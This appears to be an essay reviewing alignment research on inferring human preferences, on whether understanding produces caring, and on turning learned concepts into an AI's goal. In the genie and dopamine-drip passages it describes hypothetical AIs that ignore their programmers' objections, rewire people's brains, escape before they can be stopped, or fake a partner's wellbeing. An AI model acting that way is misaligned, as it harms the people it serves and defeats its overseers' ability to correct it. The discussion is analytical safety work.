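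Armstrong and Mindermann argue, more surprisingly, that a machine can't find the right pair by choosing the simplest, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

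Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. In one, she wants nothing and her planner is just a list of what she does. In another, she wants only to do whatever she is doing at each moment. A sensible account also has to specify how strong her self-control is, when it fails and for which foods. Real human biases involve many such details. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that includes these details will probably be longer than one that doesn't, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd accounts.

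Simplicity also can't tell a set of wants from its exact opposite. Take the woman who wants cake and plans well, reverse everything she wants, and give her a planner that aims for the opposite of whatever it receives. The two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The result is the woman who hates cake and always makes mistakes. Describing her takes only slightly more code, so the two accounts are about equally simple.

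It is a theorem, with a very short proof, that every reward function R can be made to fit a person's behaviour. That sensible accounts are longer than absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with the complexity of human bias and the long failure to find a simple theory of it. An account's length also depends on the programming language used to write it. A language could express the right account in a single character, but only someone who already knew that account could design it.

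*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a simpler result of the same kind. Suppose two worlds would produce the same records of a person's life, but the best action is different in each. A machine that sees only the records must behave the same way in both, so its chances of acting correctly in the two worlds add up to at most 100%. It will therefore be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, however long the records are. A reliable statement from the person or an experiment could show which world is the real one.

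Asking the woman what she wants would usually work, but only because people usually mean what they say. Speech is behaviour too, and a woman who always errs might always say the opposite of what she means. Nobody seriously believes this about her, but according to the theorem, our reason for rejecting it doesn't come from her behaviour alone.

### When the model of human choice is wrong

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that engineers must either assume a model of how people choose or learn one from data. Most assume one, usually the Boltzmann rule, which treats mistakes as random. If a woman wants to be healthy but eats cake nine days out of ten, this rule scores eating cake 2.2 higher than abstaining. Observing her for more days would increase the machine's confidence in this wrong answer.

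Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the standard models of human choice still let a machine learn what people want. A machine that assumes people choose perfectly has no guarantee of learning this if the assumption is wrong in any way. If it uses the Boltzmann rule instead, it will still learn which course of action is best for people as long as they choose the best action more often than any other. If the only error is in β, it will also rank all the other courses of action correctly.

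The standard models are much more sensitive to errors in how they treat time. Even when the machine's model of choice is exactly right, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem that expert behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a "shaping" term, however rich the data are. Shaping adds reward now and takes it back later, and the two amounts cancel out when future reward is discounted at the person's own rate.

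Suppose the machine assumes the woman values a pound next year at 90p today. On that assumption, borrowing £900 today and repaying £1,000 next year leaves her no better or worse off, so the machine can add any number of these loans to its model of what she wants without changing its predictions. But if she really values next year's pound at 91p, each loan costs her £10, and enough of them will outweigh everything else she cares about.

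Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that an arbitrarily small error about how much a person discounts the future can make a machine infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The same applies to small errors about the effects of the person's actions. Errors about discounting are hard to avoid because economists' estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

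These are worst cases, and a machine that already has some information about what people want could rule many of them out. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of choice led to large errors, but better models led to smaller ones. So improving the model is worthwhile, even if nobody can guarantee the result.

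People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the machine assumes only that this person's choices become nearly optimal over time, it can learn which film to recommend by copying their latest choice. But it can't, in general, learn how much they prefer thrillers to comedies, because a person with a slight preference and a person with a strong one may both end up watching only thrillers. The machine can learn this if it also assumes that the person settles into the Boltzmann pattern, because how often they still choose comedies then shows how strong their preference is.

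A helper often needs to know how much more a person values one thing than another. A robot that knows the old man likes quiet but prefers company still can't tell how much noise he would put up with for a visit from his grandchildren.

### Filling the gap with assumptions

People regularly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include judgements about what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake, and hope that a few of them, along with plenty of data, would be enough for a machine to work out what people want.

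Innate machinery may provide some of the assumptions people use to infer what others want. If Ruth uses her own feelings to read Tom's face, as Byrnes suggests, she in effect assumes that he is built much like her. A machine must get its assumptions from its engineers or from human writing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a general assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which psychologists call resource rationality. Suppose the woman buys cake after long days at work but leaves it off the list when she plans the week's meals on a quiet Sunday. If she has less attention after work, her Sunday choice is better evidence of what she wants. The account in which she hates cake and always errs looks much less plausible, because tiredness doesn't make people pick the worst option every time.

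Armstrong and Mindermann thought this approach would be extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that explaining biases as sensible in our ancestors' environment assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is "certainly not the case". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can avoid the second objection, since someone can use their time sensibly in pursuit of any goal. But their assumption still won't settle every case. Perhaps the woman's Sunday list shows what she thinks she ought to want, and she is more honest with herself on a Tuesday night.

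Looking at how a person makes decisions might help a machine learn what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand in a poker game against Bob and calls his bet, although he is playing very confidently. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he will. If Alice were a computer program, anyone could read the code and see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. To find this out about a human Alice, they would have to know what her brain activity represented, which is the symbol grounding problem again.

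Language models are an easier source of assumptions, because human writing contains many judgements about what other people want and where they go wrong. A model that has learned these judgements will probably give as little weight as we do to the idea that the woman always errs.

The drawback is that the machine inherits judgements that people dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Behaviour alone can't show which of them was right, so whoever builds the machine or wrote most of its training text influences what it infers other people want.

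### Wanting something and being better off

Even if the machine correctly infers that the woman wants cake and plans well, eating cake every day may still be bad for her. She may not know that she is developing diabetes, or she may know and want the cake anyway. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes between what people choose, what they would choose if they were rational and well informed, and what is good for them.

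Preferences can also adapt to bad conditions. Someone who has never been able to afford a dentist may stop thinking of toothache as treatable, and may not ask for treatment when it becomes available. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on the economists Amartya Sen and Samuel Bowles to argue that choices reflect adaptation and power as well as welfare. A machine that learned from this person's choices would correctly conclude that they rarely seek dental care, but it would serve them badly if it also concluded that they had little need for it.

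Preferences also change over time, even when no AI influences them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a machine aligned to a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls alignment based purely on preferences "structurally inadequate", partly because preferences are unstable. Instability alone doesn't prove this, since a machine could keep updating its model. It is harder to decide which preferences should count when a person's wishes at 20 conflict with their wishes at 60.

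Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem starts with treating preferences as basic. In their view, people often construct a preference when they need one, by judging the options against several values and weighing those values where they can. The woman's cake may do well on pleasure and on loyalty to the neighbour who bakes it, but badly on health. A machine that records only that she ate it can't predict whether she would welcome a sugar-free cake from a supermarket. Given the information that she ate it mainly for the neighbour's sake, it could predict that she probably wouldn't.

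They therefore want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as the standards of a good assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate and agree on those standards. This has some appeal because people who disagree about how to live may still agree that an assistant shouldn't lie to them or hide their food. But the assistant must still judge what would help a particular person, so it needs a model of what that person wants.

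Economists have often relied on preferences to avoid judging what makes a good life, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* acknowledges that this restraint protects pluralism. A machine that serves people's interests rather than their preferences has to decide when someone is wrong about their own life. It would respect both the woman's interests and her preferences if it told her about her blood sugar and left the choice to her. If she listens carefully and still wants the cake, the machine can no longer respect both.

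## Does knowing what people want make a system care about it?

Suppose the robot in the garden has overcome all these difficulties and knows exactly what the old man wants, including that he likes company and hates fuss. The robot could use this knowledge to look after him, to sell him things, or to keep him quiet while it does something else. Its final goal determines which it does, and it doesn't get that goal from anything it has learned about him.

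Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sum this up by saying that the genie knows, but doesn't care. The genie is a superintelligent AI whose programmers told it to make people happy but defined happiness badly, perhaps as a certain brain chemistry. It decides to put everyone on a drug drip. When people protest, it understands them perfectly, and it even understands that its programmers now think they gave it the wrong goal. It carries on because its goal refers to brain chemistry, not to anyone's opinion of the plan.

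### Why knowledge doesn't supply a goal

The idea that reasoning can't change a person's ultimate ends goes back to Aristotle and David Hume. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) adapts it to machine learning with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Within hours it had come to value its queen above its knights. But it will give up the queen to win, because it values the queen only as a means to winning.

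Petersen argues that a system could not learn a final goal in the same way, because learning requires an error signal, which measures how far the system is from where it should be. If a system used such a signal to adjust its supposed final goal, the standard behind the signal would be its real final goal, and the supposed one would only be a means to it.

This argument holds for a system that revises its goals by its own standards, but it doesn't rule out that training can produce new final goals, which Byrnes thinks happens regularly. It does give reason to doubt the narrower hope that a system with an unrelated goal will come to share human wishes just by understanding them.

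Knowing what people want can still matter a great deal if the system's goal refers to what they want, as in Bostrom's value learning. Petersen discusses Bostrom's example of an AI whose final goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. While it worked out what those values were, the AI would have little reason to harm people, since it would think that harming them probably violates those values.

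Someone still has to give the AI this goal, so Bostrom's worry about timing still applies. By the time a superintelligent AI could tell its programmers exactly what goal they should have written, it would already be acting on the one they gave it.

### The nanny with the dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, thinks the picture of the genie is incoherent. The title of his paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) comes from a scenario by Gary Marcus, in which a computer told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously suggested making people happy by rewiring their brains so that they enjoyed sitting in bottles. Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent for suggesting the same thing.

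Loosemore argues that such a machine would know that its reasoning sometimes goes wrong, because many of its concepts are vague, new information can overturn its beliefs, and it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers then told it that the drip conflicted with everything they had meant, it could go ahead only by treating its own conclusion as beyond question, an assumption he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He predicts that a machine built on this doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. In a later version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only that it would become "(probably) safer".

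Loosemore blames the scenarios on one kind of design, in which a machine deduces plans from explicit statements of its goals. He prefers what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. A single badly worded goal then can't determine everything the system does, because the rest of its knowledge also constrains its behavior. He cites the roughly seven billion humans as working examples of this design, and says there are no working examples of general intelligence based on logic. Neural networks are also more like swarm relaxation than like a logic engine.

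An online reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, denies that Yudkowsky assumes any such doctrine. The AI he imagines can be humble about all its beliefs and will update them when people object, but the new beliefs hardly affect what it does because they have little to do with its goal. Another participant suggests that Loosemore's real target is "value infallibility". An AI that wants human brains to match a chemical sample might be wrong about how to achieve this, and would listen to advice. But arguments about true happiness or human rights could not persuade it that it had misread its goal.

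Loosemore concedes in the same exchange that with certain planning mechanisms "you absolutely would get the crazy (to us) behaviors". He isn't worried, because he thinks a machine with such a mechanism would behave incoherently throughout its development and never learn enough to outsmart anyone. That may be true of a machine whose plans keep defeating its own goals. But a machine can also be very good at achieving goals its makers dislike, and like the burglar, it needn't be confused about anything.

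Loosemore is more persuasive when he suggests adding code that compares the machine's goals with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky worries that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult them before acting would rewire them before asking. This is a good answer if the check comes first and the machine can't get round it. Understanding what people want then makes the machine safer, because it can tell which plans its programmers would object to. But the machine consults them because someone designed it to, not because it is intelligent.

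The same difficulty comes up when another participant asks Loosemore what final goal he would choose. He suggests a long, "vague and generous" statement that covers friendliness and warns against going to extremes, though he doubts that goals written in words work at all. The participant replies that this is close to telling the machine to "do it right". A machine could follow that instruction as intended only if it already aimed at what its programmers meant. So Loosemore establishes that understanding can prevent absurd literalism in a machine designed to let its understanding influence its goals, but not that every intelligent machine will be designed that way.

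### Stopping in time to use what the system knows

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar objection in a public debate on AI risk. Someone had suggested that an AI told to fix climate change might eliminate humans because they cause carbon emissions. She called this "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence", because a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand why they had made the request. Herd replies in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* that she is half right. Understanding what people want wouldn't make the machine want it too, but its engineers could use that understanding to give it better goals.

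Herd thinks early writers on alignment overlooked this because they expected an AI's abilities to grow suddenly and unpredictably. If a system might escape before anyone could stop it, engineers would have to set its goals before it learned anything, and so couldn't use what it later learned. Herd argues that deep neural networks improve at a fairly predictable rate, at least until they reach human level and begin improving themselves. Engineers could therefore pause training once a system understood human wishes reasonably well but wasn't yet dangerous, and point its goals at the concepts it had learned.

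Herd sees a rough version of this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A limited set of human judgements can shape a language model's answers to a wide range of questions, because the model already has well-formed concepts for those judgements to pick out. He doesn't think this method is enough by itself, and has more hope for writing an agent's goals in ordinary language and for Byrnes's plan to make a learned concept the goal.

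If Herd is right about the pace of learning, he has answered the objection about timing. The programmers no longer have to describe human values from scratch to a machine that understands nothing. They still have to pick the right concept and connect it to the system's motives before the system starts to direct its own learning, which is when Herd expects the smooth progress to end. He describes the result as only a loose initial fit with human values, and leaves open whether it would survive further learning.

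### Two agents and one supply of food

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, knowing what another person feels or needs, from affective empathy, in which one's own state changes with the other person's, so that their distress is bad for oneself. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the two separately in simulated agents. Their simplest game is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

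One agent, the possessor, has food. The other, the partner, has none and can do nothing to get any. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at every step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. At each step the possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes the food, which sets the partner's energy to high. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

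The possessor's reward depends on its drive D, a number that is larger the worse its condition:

reward = β × (D before − D after)

Here β is a positive constant that only sets the scale. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If the possessor's reward depends only on its own drive, it should always eat, because passing the food risks lowering its own energy.

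The researchers compared four conditions. In the "none" condition, the possessor knew nothing of the partner's energy and had only its own drive. With cognitive empathy, it could observe the partner's energy, but its drive was unchanged. With affective empathy, it couldn't observe the partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive was added to its own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

With full empathy, it had both the information and the shared drive.

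The shared drive changes which action is better for the possessor. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. Passing the food reduces the partner's drive by about 2.94, which reduces the possessor's total drive by 1.47. It also carries a 10% chance of raising the possessor's own drive by 2.94, an expected increase of about 0.29. Without the shared drive, passing the food has the same expected increase but no reduction to offset it.

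Over 20 training runs per condition, possessors learned to share only when they had the shared drive. Those with cognitive empathy alone could see that the partner was starving, yet did no better than those with no information. The information became useful once the shared drive gave them a reason to use it. Possessors with affective empathy alone passed food very often because they couldn't tell when the partner needed it, while those with full empathy, who had both the drive and the information, passed it more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

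Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger worlds. In one, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the other, both agents moved freely on a flat field, and an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it. Agents with affective empathy learned to rescue each other, while agents that could only observe each other's condition did not. Each might later have needed rescuing, but accidents happened only once every 2,000 steps on average, so this gave them only a weak selfish reason to help.

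### Reading another agent's face

In these first experiments, the simulation gave the possessor its partner's true energy level, which no animal or robot could count on knowing. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from the agent's internal state. The possessor then had to work out its partner's state from these numbers.

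The possessor did this by learning from its own states. It knew both its own energy and its own expression, so it could train a second network, the self-decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to the partner's expression and used the estimate in place of the partner's true state in the shared drive. This is close to how Ruth infers Tom's feelings in Byrnes's theory, using predictors trained on her own.

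In the row of five squares, the pairs survived for the following average numbers of steps:

| Possessor's empathy | Trained self-decoder | Untrained self-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 356 | 368 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full | 2,625 | 1,125 |

An agent in this world loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies when it is one unit below its ideal level. A partner that starts at the ideal level and never eats would last about 333 steps, so the possessors with cognitive empathy were probably giving their partners almost no food. The apparent advantage of full over affective empathy is less certain, because both averages have margins of error of about 500 steps.

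Untrained decoders, which were random networks, also helped pairs survive much longer when the drive was shared. Yoshida and Man hadn't expected this. They suggest it may be related to energy varying continuously in this world, since they didn't see it in the simpler game. Perhaps even a random decoder's output changes as the partner gets hungrier, which may be enough to give the possessor a crude reason to respond.

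The self-decoder works because both agents turn internal states into expressions in exactly the same way. Yoshida and Man justify this by assuming that animals of one species express their feelings through similar mechanisms. A robot doesn't share such mechanisms with the old man, so it would have to learn to infer his feelings from other evidence, such as what people say about their feelings.

Cognitive empathy was almost certain to fail, because the possessor was rewarded only for its own upkeep. The partner's death ended the run, but the possessor received no direct penalty for it, since it earned reward for reducing its drive and not for staying alive. The experiment therefore shows that information about a partner's state doesn't by itself give an agent a motive to help. Yoshida and Man didn't test an agent whose final goal was to give the partner what it was predicted to want, so the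 experiment doesn't show that a goal defined by a preference model would fail.

If anything, the results are mildly encouraging for a goal that rests on a learned model. With the self-decoder, the possessor learned to help even though its concern for the partner rested on a learned estimate. But in these small worlds, the possessor could change the partner's expression only by feeding it, so it couldn't make the estimate look good while the partner starved. A powerful AI might find many ways to do that.

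### People who know and don't care

The seven billion people Loosemore cites as working examples include some who understand others well and hurt them anyway. Some of these people have psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness, shallow emotions and a lack of remorse. If moral knowledge made people care about others, people who don't care should also lack that knowledge.

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) tested this with 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. The participants answered 21 moral dilemmas in which harming one person would bring some benefit, usually to others. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The other 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

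All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal harm, with no significant difference between the groups. The psychopathic offenders also gave roughly the same answers as everyone else when asked how important it is to keep promises or not to steal. But in a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups and not in the psychopathic offenders. Cima and colleagues concluded that normal emotional responses aren't necessary for this kind of moral judgement.

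Cima's study included only 14 psychopathic offenders, so it could easily have missed a real difference. On four of the dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, these men were 20 to 40 percentage points more willing to accept it. The question was also worded as "Would you" do it, so it measured choice as much as judgement. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, measured the two separately and found a difference only in what people said they would do. This fits the idea of knowing without caring rather better than Cima's result does, because the difference appears in choices, where motivation should matter most.

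Other researchers dispute that the knowledge is intact. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes the link between psychopathy and a greater willingness to harm one person for the good of others as well replicated. It also reports that people with high psychopathy scores respond less to moral norms. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy hardly affected people's judgements about causing physical harm but impaired their judgements about frightening others. Perhaps someone who feels little at another person's fear also learns less about why it is wrong to cause it. Knowing and caring are therefore only partly separate in these people.

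To study empathy, Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola, Christian Keysers and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and a control group while showing them short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The participants first just watched the films, then saw them again and tried to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' hands in similar ways to see which brain regions responded to being touched.

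When they simply watched, the offenders with psychopathy showed less activity than the controls in brain regions involved in their own actions, sensations and emotions. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers asked them to empathise, according to the press release reproduced in Therapy Toronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*. Keysers, quoted by Yandell in *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*, compared their empathy to a switch and said that "by default, it seems to be off". If so, even the ability to simulate another person's feelings doesn't ensure concern, because a person may use it only when it suits them. The researchers did not show that psychopathic people turn their empathy on and off in this way in daily life.

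Activity in these regions also doesn't prove that the offenders felt anything. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review of such research, calls that interpretation "somewhat speculative" because it rests only on brain scans. Another scanning study from 2013, *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking*, found that deliberate effort didn't remove the difference. When participants imagined someone else in pain, those who scored higher for the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, which are involved in fear and distress. Among the highly psychopathic participants, these scores also predicted the response of the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, so some of them may have understood the other person's pain and enjoyed it.

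## Can a learned concept of human interests be made into an AI's goal?

Herd's goal selection from learned knowledge depends on engineers being able to turn a concept that an AI has already learned into its goal. This may be possible because engineers can read and change every number inside the system. Nobody can make a similar change to the brain of someone who understands other people's pain but doesn't care about it.

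Herd (2024) compares setting an AI's goals to teaching an alien about kindness without a shared language. You could show it many scenes of people helping other people and animals, but it might learn the concept of charity instead, and look down on it. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it thought of something like kindness and then signal that this was what you meant. Reinforcement learning resembles the first method, because the system has to guess what the rewarded examples have in common, while goal selection resembles the second.

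Herd also expects a system that learns mainly by prediction to have richer concepts to choose from, because it gets more detailed feedback. When a language model predicts the next word of a text, the feedback is the correct word out of many thousands, but when a person rates its answer, the feedback is a single number. Herd thinks the success of language models supports this, though when a reader asked for a rigorous comparison, he didn't know of one. He also says the method is cheap and would fit the kinds of AI that companies are likely to build anyway.

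### Turning up one concept

Byrnes introduces his plan for "mediocre alignment" with the example of a person who comes to love the moon. Someone they hugely admire tells them that the moon is wonderful, and from then on everything connected with it appeals to them. They collect moon-themed trading cards and would be horrified by a plan to blow it up. Their brain now gives the concept of the moon a much higher value, although they have learned nothing new about the moon itself.

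To do the same to the robot in the garden, engineers would first train it until it understood phrases such as "human flourishing". They would then look for the pattern of activity that represents the concept, perhaps by playing the robot videos in which people say the words. After checking when else the pattern becomes active and what it connects to, they would edit the critic to give this pattern a very high value and everything else zero. The robot would then judge a plan by how strongly the thought of it activated the concept.

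In Byrnes's simplified picture, the critic scores a thought by adding up the values of its parts:

V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ...

Here v is the value of a concept and w is its weight in the thought. Suppose flourishing has a value of 100 and a weight of 0.3 in the thought "charge my battery so that I can help people flourish". The thought scores 30, even though charging the battery scores nothing by itself.

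If a thought's score were simply the sum of its concepts' scores, the thought of ending human flourishing would also score well, because it contains the concept of human flourishing. Byrnes thinks brains avoid this by reversing the sign when a thought has something present at first and then gone, which would explain why the moon lover hates the supervillain's plan. He is still unsure of the details, which engineers would have to get right.

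No real robot could trace every small action back to human flourishing, so Byrnes would let useful habits such as charging the battery gain some value of their own. He admits that the robot might then come to treat them as ends in themselves. He is less worried that it would trick itself into believing that everyone is flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't be satisfied with a paper circle taped to the ceiling.

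When Byrnes published the plan in 2023, he said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future, but thought it plausible. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he still lists it as one of his two "sketchy plans"; the other is to design a better reward function. He has become more pessimistic about it, partly because the concept may change as the AI keeps learning.

### Redirecting a search

Wentworth describes a related plan, "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The plan assumes a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will learn many of the same concepts because those concepts make the world easier to predict. It also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search inside the AI, a process that can take almost any goal and look for ways to achieve it.

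If both assumptions hold, engineers find the search and the concept they want, and make that concept the search's target. The search then looks for plans that achieve it. Unlike the critic in Byrnes's plan, the search would emerge during training, so engineers wouldn't know in advance where to make the edit.

Wentworth likes the plan mainly because it removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system trained towards one goal ends up with another. Engineers would still have to choose the right goal. He doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

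In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind doubted that real systems would contain such a search. An AI that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans, so it needs shortcuts that suggest a few good ones. If it learned those shortcuts for its old goal, changing the target may only let it choose the best of ten plans suggested for the old goal. Another researcher, Mark Xu, gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Someone could tell its search to keep as many pawns as possible, but much of its skill lies in judging whether a position is winning, which would be little help in keeping pawns.

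Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide wherever the exit is. He also pointed to a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas, and planning April Fools' jokes. People clearly have some ability to plan for whatever goal they are given. Shah asked whether someone with full access to an adult's brain could easily redirect it to a new goal. Wentworth said basically yes, though the redirected adult would pursue that goal with a single-mindedness that normal people don't have.

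Shah came to accept that a system could work like this, but still expected specialised skills to matter more. If he is right, a redirected AI might pursue human interests clumsily. Another participant thought that could be good enough. Xu worried that such an AI would lose out to rivals whose skills matched their goals, so this clumsiness matters most if many powerful AIs are competing.

### Writing the goal in words

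Herd is most hopeful about agents built on language models. These agents are programs that repeatedly prompt a language model to plan and take the next step, usually with some form of memory. Engineers write the goal in ordinary language and edit only that text. They don't have to locate the concept inside the model, because the words activate it. The program includes the text in the prompt whenever the model plans, and relies on the model's tendency to follow instructions.

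This makes it easy to see what goal the engineers chose. They can also read much of the agent's reasoning and have a separate system review its plans before it acts. But a reader of Herd's proposal objected that telling a system its goal doesn't make it care. A small boy may know from his mother that it's wrong to hit his friends, but this matters to him only because he is attached to her. Herd replied that parents can only suggest goals to a child, whereas engineers could connect the concept directly to whatever drives the machine's choices.

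That is a good defence of Byrnes's plan, but a goal written in words is more like the mother's instruction. It works only because training has already made the model tend to act on such text, and in current models some of that training is reinforcement learning. Herd (2025) acknowledges part of this difficulty in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*. Developers train current models to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and any of these aims might override the written goal at a critical moment.

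When another reader pointed out that ordinary training from human feedback is already a rough kind of goal selection, Herd agreed and said that perhaps he should have called his own approach explicit goal selection. He thinks feedback selects a vague and possibly dangerous goal, something like "do things people like in these contexts". So the advantage of his approach depends on whether engineers can tell which concept they have selected.

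### The right concept among its neighbours

Engineers who search the robot's mind for "human flourishing" will find many things active at once. Byrnes worries, for example, about confusing flourishing with a person saying the word. The robot must also be able to distinguish the real world from videos, and Byrnes suspects this may require some training in a robot body.

Even the right concept may be too vague to serve as a goal. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) argues that systems learn concepts only as precisely as their training requires. A robot could predict nearly everything people write about flourishing and still have a concept too imprecise to settle whether a person who never feels sad is flourishing. If engineers made that concept the robot's goal, the goal would be vague too.

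Wentworth describes a deeper difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Suppose the old man wants his sister in Canada to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing she is. He can act only on his beliefs, so his choices look the same whether those beliefs are right or wrong. A robot that learned from those choices might conclude that forging a cheerful letter from her is as good as making her happy.

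In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds where the pictures happen to include mass graves, and higher ranks to worlds where mass killings also occur but don't appear in the pictures. The AI may then learn that people prefer genocides to be kept out of the news.

In mathematical terms, the man's values are a function u(X), where X stands for things in his model of the world. Most of these things, such as his sister's happiness, are latent variables, which he can't observe directly and has to infer. He chooses whatever he believes will give the highest expected value of u(X). The robot should raise u(X) itself, not just his estimate of it. To do that, it must work out what in its own model corresponds to X.

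Suppose a man wants his late wife's ghost to be at peace, but there are no ghosts. A robot trying to serve his interests can't fulfill that wish. It could adopt his model of the world, but then it would make his mistakes. If it keeps its own model, some of what he cares about may not exist in it.

People deal with milder versions of this problem fairly well. *The pointer resolution problem* gives the example of an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he is wondering whether to eat meat. A helpful person today would try to answer his underlying question of whether animals matter morally. A language model could probably do this too, because it was trained on a great deal of writing by people with different views of the world.

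Wentworth also thinks some concepts refer to things in the world. Even an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that studying one helps it predict others. The sister's happiness is probably real in the way a tree is, rather than something that exists only in people's beliefs, like a ghost. But the engineers still have to select the concept of her being happy rather than the concept of her brother believing she is, and the two go together in most of the text a model learns from.

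### What researchers can find inside a model

A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of these lists, like north-east on a map. To find a concept's direction, researchers compare the lists the model produces for texts that express the concept with those it produces for texts that don't. They can then "steer" the model by adding some of that direction to its lists, and see how its behaviour changes.

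Researchers can find directions related to human values. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found several in Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. The words most closely linked to the "achievement" direction included "perseverance" and "persistence", and those for "hedonism" included "indulge" and "treats". This is good evidence that the directions concern the right topics, but it doesn't show whether the "achievement" direction represents achievement or just talk about achievement.

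The choice of examples also matters. *BACH-V* (2026) looked for ten values, including equality, integrity and cooperation, using texts that another language model, GPT-4o, had written and scored. A direction for equality found this way will partly reflect how GPT-4o writes about equality and scores it.

Strengthening one value in a model may also change related ones, so engineers who strengthened cooperation might get more obedience too. *Steering Geometry* (2026) points out that earlier work on steering usually checked only whether the intended behaviour changed. It therefore measures how steering towards one value affects the others, and compares the directions inside models with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's map of human values, which places compatible values close together and conflicting ones apart.

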